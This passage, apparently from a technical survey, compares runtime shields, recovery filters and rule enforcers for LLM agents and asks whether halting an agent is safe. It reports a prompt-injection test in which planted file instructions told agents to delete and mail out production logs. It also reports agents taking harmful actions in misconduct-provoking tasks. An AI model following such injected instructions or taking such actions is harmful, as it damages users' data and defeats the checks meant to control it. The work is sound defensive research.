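The second test was a sandbox that imitates a file system. The agent had to make an authorised change in a protected directory after getting confirmation. It could cause harm by giving itself access before the confirmation and then writing or deleting, or by deleting files elsewhere and then sending a message. Neither sequence appeared in the 4,000 logged episodes. A simpler method assigned zero probability to unseen events, so it certified zero risk and blocked nothing. Under that method, a hostile agent caused harm every time. The robust shield prevented this by forbidding 4.2% of state-action pairs.

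Seven controllers then ran behind that shield: a scripted agent and three sizes of the language model Qwen2.5, each at two randomness settings. Each controller ran 150 episodes of at most ten calls. In 39 of the 150, a file contained a planted instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out, an attack called *prompt injection*. Without the shield, between 0% and 84.7% of episodes were harmful, depending on the controller. With it, none of the 1,050 episodes was harmful. At 95% confidence, the rate of harm is therefore at most 2% for each controller and at most 0.29% on average across them.

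The shield did not prevent useful work either. At the less random setting, the largest model succeeded in 55.3% of its episodes with or without the shield. The middle-sized model's success rate rose from 3.3% to 38.7% with the shield, because after a blocked call the model went back to get the confirmation it had skipped.

### The safe-stop assumption

The third assumption makes a halt safe at every step before a failure, so it assumes much of what an abort condition has to establish. Baheri and Wei use it to prove that a certified shield always exists, since a shield that permits only HALT has zero risk from any state that isn't unsafe.

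In the orders database, let F be the only unsafe state, let each call take one minute, and count waiting as a call. Suppose the shield lets the agent start the split, finish the move in time, or halt. Finishing leads to D, and HALT is assumed to lead to the safe end state, so the computed risk is zero. But if an admitted agent halts in C and nobody intervenes, the records become corrupt with probability 1, although the certificate gives a probability of 0.

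This can happen even if the agent isn't malicious. In the experiments with language models, the harness blocked each forbidden call and prompted the language model again, but imposed HALT at the fourth refusal in a row. A confused agent could therefore trigger the corruption in C by repeatedly proposing something that the shield forbids. The formal model also assumes that a blocked proposal leaves the state unchanged, but the fifteen-minute clock in C keeps running while the agent chooses another action.

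In B the assumption is true only if the firm doesn't count a long freeze as a failure.

HALT hands control to a person, who might still save the records. At minute 2 of C, that person has one minute to start an undo or eight minutes to start finishing. The safe-stop assumption therefore depends partly on how fast people respond, which the model does not represent.

An engineer could drop the assumption and let the database keep running after HALT. Every shield has to permit HALT, so over a long enough horizon, dropping the assumption amounts to requiring forward invariance under "do nothing". No shield that allows the split could then pass.

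A less drastic repair is to make HALT start an abort routine and to count as unsafe every state from which that routine can't reach the safe set in time. Baheri and Wei's iteration would then bound the probability that an agent enters a state with no working abort. This requires first computing the region of timed return, the states from which the routine does get back in time. Treating the states outside that region as permanent may overestimate the danger, because an agent might still find its way back, but it will not underestimate it.

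The 1,050 episodes don't test the safe-stop assumption. In the sandbox, harm comes only from calls the agent makes, so nothing can go wrong after a halt.

The choice of predicates can also hide a danger. Baheri and Wei offer a statistical test of whether the next state depends on the previous state as well as the current one. When they removed the predicate for confirmation, the test found this dependence in four of the seven cases with enough data. The test can expose a bad list of predicates, but passing it doesn't prove that the list is good. If "orders are split" were the only predicate for C, the description of C would omit the clock, and logs of successful moves would not reveal the omission because the clock never runs out in them.

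### Recovery instead of refusal

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Refusal to Recovery* that refusing to act can be unsafe. Their example is an agent that is driving a car towards an obstacle at high speed and refuses to steer. Most guardrails for language models only detect and block bad outputs, so they cannot steer the car away from the obstacle.

Their state is an internal encoding of the agent's recent text observations and actions. They define failure by its effects in the world, through a margin ℓ that is negative after a crash or when a budget is overspent. The safety value of a state z is the best worst moment that any policy can achieve:

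V(z) = max over policies of the minimum over time of ℓ

The states where V is at least zero form the viability kernel, here defined for a text-based agent. A filter allows the agent's action if its estimated value is positive, and otherwise replaces it with a fallback policy's action. Pandya and colleagues train a small language model to supply both the estimate and the fallback, and call the result ReGuard.

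One test of ReGuard involves a shopping cart that must total no more than $50 at checkout, with at most five removals before then. Suppose a cart holds five items at $16 and five at $8, $120 in all. Removing the five expensive items leaves $40. An agent that first removes one cheap item can still get down to $48, but if it removes two, the lowest total it can reach is $56. The cart has then passed its point of no return, even though three removals remain. In the actual test, ReGuard kept the cart within budget from seven of eight starting positions, compared with five for the model it was trained from. GPT-4o, a much larger model, also managed seven without special training.

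In simulated driving among obstacles, ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A controller that received the car's exact position reached the goal in 85.2%. ReGuard's main weakness is that it overestimates its ability to recover. It classified as unsafe only 56% of the proposed actions after which its own fallback failed. This is similar to the problem with the robot arms, whose aborts began too late.

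Pandya and colleagues also compared ReGuard with a guardrail that predicts only whether the next action will cause a crash, and then stops. That guardrail had the lowest failure rate, but only because stopping ended the simulation before the car hit anything. It did not increase the number of cars that reached the goal. Adding a good recovery policy barely helped, because the guardrail raised the alarm too late for the car to recover.

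The fallback policy avoids failure but does not bring the system to a safe set. In the driving test, the agent controls only the steering, so the car can never be left alone during the drive. If the owner called off the drive, the filter would have to keep working. Training also requires a simulator that gives the true consequences of actions, and Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many areas where people use agents lack one.

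In another test, the model could only advise a simulated driver, played by another language model. With its advice, the share of safe arrivals rose from 44.9% to 64.2%. When the driver listened only to advice that sounded urgent, the share rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. The filter had received the correct manoeuvre and only had to phrase it, so the remaining failures occurred partly because a return depends on the driver's cooperation.

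### Rules about the order of tool calls

Business rules often require actions to happen in a certain sequence. For example, an agent may have to identify a customer before opening an order. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a program that enforces such rules at every tool call. Its state consists of the record of calls and results, and data it looks up in the tools' databases. Before a call runs, a logic solver checks whether, with that call added to the record, some continuation could still satisfy every rule. If not, the model has to propose something else.

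Some rules demand a later action, such as

After(open file f, close file f)

which requires the agent to close every file it opens. An agent that stops between the two calls breaks the rule although each of its calls was permitted. Agent-C therefore distinguishes two endings. When the model stops calling tools, the solver checks whether the record satisfies all the rules as it stands. If it does, the session ends as *safe*, and otherwise as an *error*, which means that required calls may be missing. Kamath and colleagues prove that every session with a safe ending complies with the rules. For an error ending there is no such guarantee, and no routine makes the missing calls.

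A firm could add the rule that after every split of the orders, the agent must either undo the split or finish. If the agent stopped at minute 5 of C, Agent-C would correctly mark the ending as an error, but the orders would still be split. The rule also has no deadline, so at minute 14, with nothing under way, the solver would still find a permitted continuation in which the agent finishes later. The solver shows that compliance is logically possible, not that the agent can enforce it.

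Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. With Agent-C, all sessions complied with the rules, as its design guarantees. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied in 93.0% of the ordinary shop tasks and 70.0% of the airline tasks, and it completed the harmful action in 29.4% of the 17 shop tasks designed to provoke misconduct. Agent-C reduced this last figure to zero. It also slightly increased the share of ordinary tasks that the model completed within the rules, from 76.5% to 80.5% for the shop and from 42.0% to 43.5% for the airline.

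*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) checks a whole plan before the agent makes its first call. A language model writes the plan as a network of states and conditional steps, and a verifier tries to prove three things: every call meets its tool's requirements, the plan never gets stuck, and every path obeys the rules. A plan can end in an *accepting* state, where the task is complete, or a *halting* state, where it cannot safely continue. The rules have to hold at both kinds of ending. Under the rule about split orders, the verifier would reject a database plan that halts in C, and the planning model would have to add a branch that undoes or finishes the move before halting.

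This comes closer to proving a safe stop than the other systems do, but it covers only the stops written into the plan. If a tool returns a result that its description rules out, Soteria ends the execution at once, which He and colleagues call an abort but which is a halt in the terms used here. If the call that splits the orders returned such a result, nobody would carry out the finish. An engineer could extend the check by adding a branch for an abort order to every state of the plan. Because Soteria's plans contain no loops, the number of calls in the longest such branch would also give a deadline.

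The agent may also depart from the verified plan, which is only guidance in the standard mode, so Soteria checks each tool call as well. In an experiment without these checks, verified plans still led to 12 violations with one model and 22 with another on 50 airline tasks. There were no violations when the checks were used, across 207 tasks and four models.

Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88.0% of the airline tasks within the rules, compared with 56.0% with the best alternative. Each task cost about two and a half times as much as it did without a guardrail. On longer tasks with files and documents, the model completed only 18.6%, still more than the 11.6% it completed without a guardrail. He and colleagues corrected and added some rules while reviewing the results, so the zero depends on rules that were not fixed from the start.

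### Actions that leave a way back

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, study owners who change their instructions while an agent is working. They separate the agent's context, which a program can always cut back to an earlier point, from the state of the world, and sort actions by what they do to the world:

| Class | Effect on the world | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | None | Reading a file |
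| Reversible | An exact inverse exists | Creating a file |
| Compensable | A further action makes the result acceptable | Sending an email and then a correction |
| Irreversible | No compensation exists, or it costs too much | Deleting unique data without a backup |

The central result is that if the agent has carried out a compensable action that conflicts with the new instructions, no algorithm can avoid having to compensate for it. If the conflicting action is irreversible, the agent cannot fully satisfy the new instructions. The proof only applies the definitions, but it implies that a better model can't repair a plan that has already deleted the old database. Only different tools or a different order of steps could have prevented the problem.

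The classes work less well when reversibility depends on time. Splitting the orders is reversible at minute 2 of C, when a direct undo still succeeds, but not at minute 5, so the class has to belong to an action in a particular state. Zhai and colleagues also measure the share of a task's tools that are idempotent or reversible, and infer from it a minimum expected number of costly actions in a run. That inference is invalid because an agent may use some tools more than others. If a quarter of the tools are costly, their formula predicts at least five costly actions in twenty, but an agent that reads nineteen files and sends one email has taken only one.

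Their algorithm looks for the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions, undoes or compensates for that action and everything after it, and makes a new plan. Under their assumptions about costs, going back further would only waste work. But the search skips reversible actions. If the firm calls off the move at minute 2 of C, the agent has taken only reversible steps, so the algorithm finds no conflict and undoes nothing. The outcome then depends on whether the new plan includes the undo and starts it within a minute.

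The published procedure also undoes actions from the earliest to the latest. Suppose the agent had begun by emailing customers that orders would pause, and this email was the first conflict. The procedure would then delete the new copy of the data too early. A saga prevents this mistake by undoing actions in reverse order.

Zhai and colleagues tested the algorithm on tasks such as planning an event or a journey, using simulated tools with the class of each action marked in advance. In 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3, the quality of the results was statistically indistinguishable from that of starting again, and the agent discarded 14.6 times fewer completed steps.

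Kang and colleagues adapt compensation to AI agents in a system called POLAR. A person first lists which actions reverse or compensate for which others, and under what conditions. Before each call that changes something, POLAR uses this list and the current database to assemble a sequence of steps that would undo the call. Each step gets a score from 0 to 1. Exact inverses score high, compensating actions lose points for any effects they leave in place, and a step scores 0 if no reversal or compensation is available. The sequence's score is that of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR vetoes the call if this score is below 0.80.

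Kang and colleagues contrast this with two systems that recover afterwards. By their account, SagaLLM prepares compensating actions when it builds a workflow and runs them in reverse order after a failure. STRATUS divides the work into limited transactions, saves a checkpoint for each, and has a separate agent undo the recorded actions if a measure of severity gets worse. POLAR's veto prevents some irreversible actions, but it does not carry out the sequences it finds, so the owner still needs an abort routine.

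Kang and colleagues describe the sequence as a hypothesis about recovery, not a proof. POLAR does not simulate the state after the call, and an approval can go out of date. For example, a twelve-minute undo is possible when the agent asks to split the orders, so POLAR could approve the call. Four minutes later the undo would come too late, but POLAR checks again only when the agent proposes another change.

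POLAR had mixed effects on task success in simulated customer service, improving the average score in eight of eighteen combinations of model and business area. On airline tasks, four of six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1, while the two strongest lost points. On shop tasks, one model lost 0.24. The score measures task success, so it doesn't show how much harm the vetoes prevented.

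### Revoking a plan's authority

After an owner cancels a plan, some of its output may still arrive. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Serving a Revisable World*, using vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. Across 18 trials in which they cancelled a request, 170 more tokens (fragments of text) reached the recipient after the new plan had replaced the old one. If such tokens completed a tool call, the software around the model could carry it out after the order to stop.

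Zhang and colleagues' system, RETIRE, gives each plan a version number. Output takes effect only if it carries the current number, so when the owner replaces the plan, output from the old version immediately stops taking effect, even while parts of that version are still running. The new version can then reuse the old one's stored calculations for text that both plans share. They summarise this order as "revoke first, preserve second". In paired tests, the new plan's first token arrived a median of 17.1% sooner than after an ordinary cancellation and restart. In a replay of interruptions recorded from coding agents, no output from an abandoned plan took effect.

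Revocation makes a halt reliable and protects an abort routine from further commands by the old plan, but it doesn't undo anything. In the database example, split orders stay split, a copying job on another server continues, and customers still have the email. The version number controls only what leaves the model's server, and these effects are already outside that server. If the owner cancels the plan without replacing it, the plan only halts.

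### Comparing what happens at a stop

| System | What counts as a state | Which states are safe | What stopping does | Horizon | Is stopping safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baheri and Wei | Yes-or-no facts about the environment | The end state after HALT | Hands control to a person | A fixed number of calls, ten in the sandbox | Assumed |
| ReGuard (Pandya and colleagues) | Encoded recent observations and actions | Those from which the agent can avoid failure, as estimated by a trained model | A fallback policy takes over | Unlimited in the definition | Stopping may cause harm; recovery tested in simulation, not proved |
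| Agent-C (Kamath and colleagues) | Record of calls and tool data | Those where the record satisfies every rule | Ends the session, as safe or as an error | The session, without deadlines | Proved to obey the rules for safe endings only |
| Soteria (He and colleagues) | Position in the plan, its data and the record of calls | Planned endings that satisfy every rule | Ends as planned, or at once if a tool misbehaves | The whole plan | Proved to obey the rules for planned endings, if the tools behave as described |
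| Revision algorithm (Zhai and colleagues) | The agent's context and the world | Those acceptable under the new instructions | Undoes conflicting work and makes a new plan | Until the revision is complete, without a deadline | Assumed for actions labelled reversible or compensable |
| POLAR (Kang and colleagues) | Current database entries | Those with a sufficiently good way back | Refuses one call | One proposed action | Assumed from a hand-written list |
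| RETIRE (Zhang and colleagues) | Plan version and server memory | Not defined for the outside world | Blocks further output from the old plan | From revocation onwards | Not addressed |

Most of the evidence about these agents' actions comes from sandboxes, simulated customers or simulated tools. Soteria's file and document tasks used working tools on local servers. Such tests can show whether a filter blocks a forbidden call, but the test environment often stops changing once the agent stops, which hides the kind of harm that follows a halt in C.

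A direct test of abortability would stop the agent after each call, let the environment run until nothing more changes, and then check for failures and unfinished tasks. It would then repeat this using the abort routine instead of simply stopping the agent, and time the return. Baheri and Wei's 1,050 episodes of at most ten calls would have up to 10,500 stopping points for each procedure, which is feasible in a sandbox. The sandbox would need processes that continue without the agent, such as a website that keeps sending orders to two databases.
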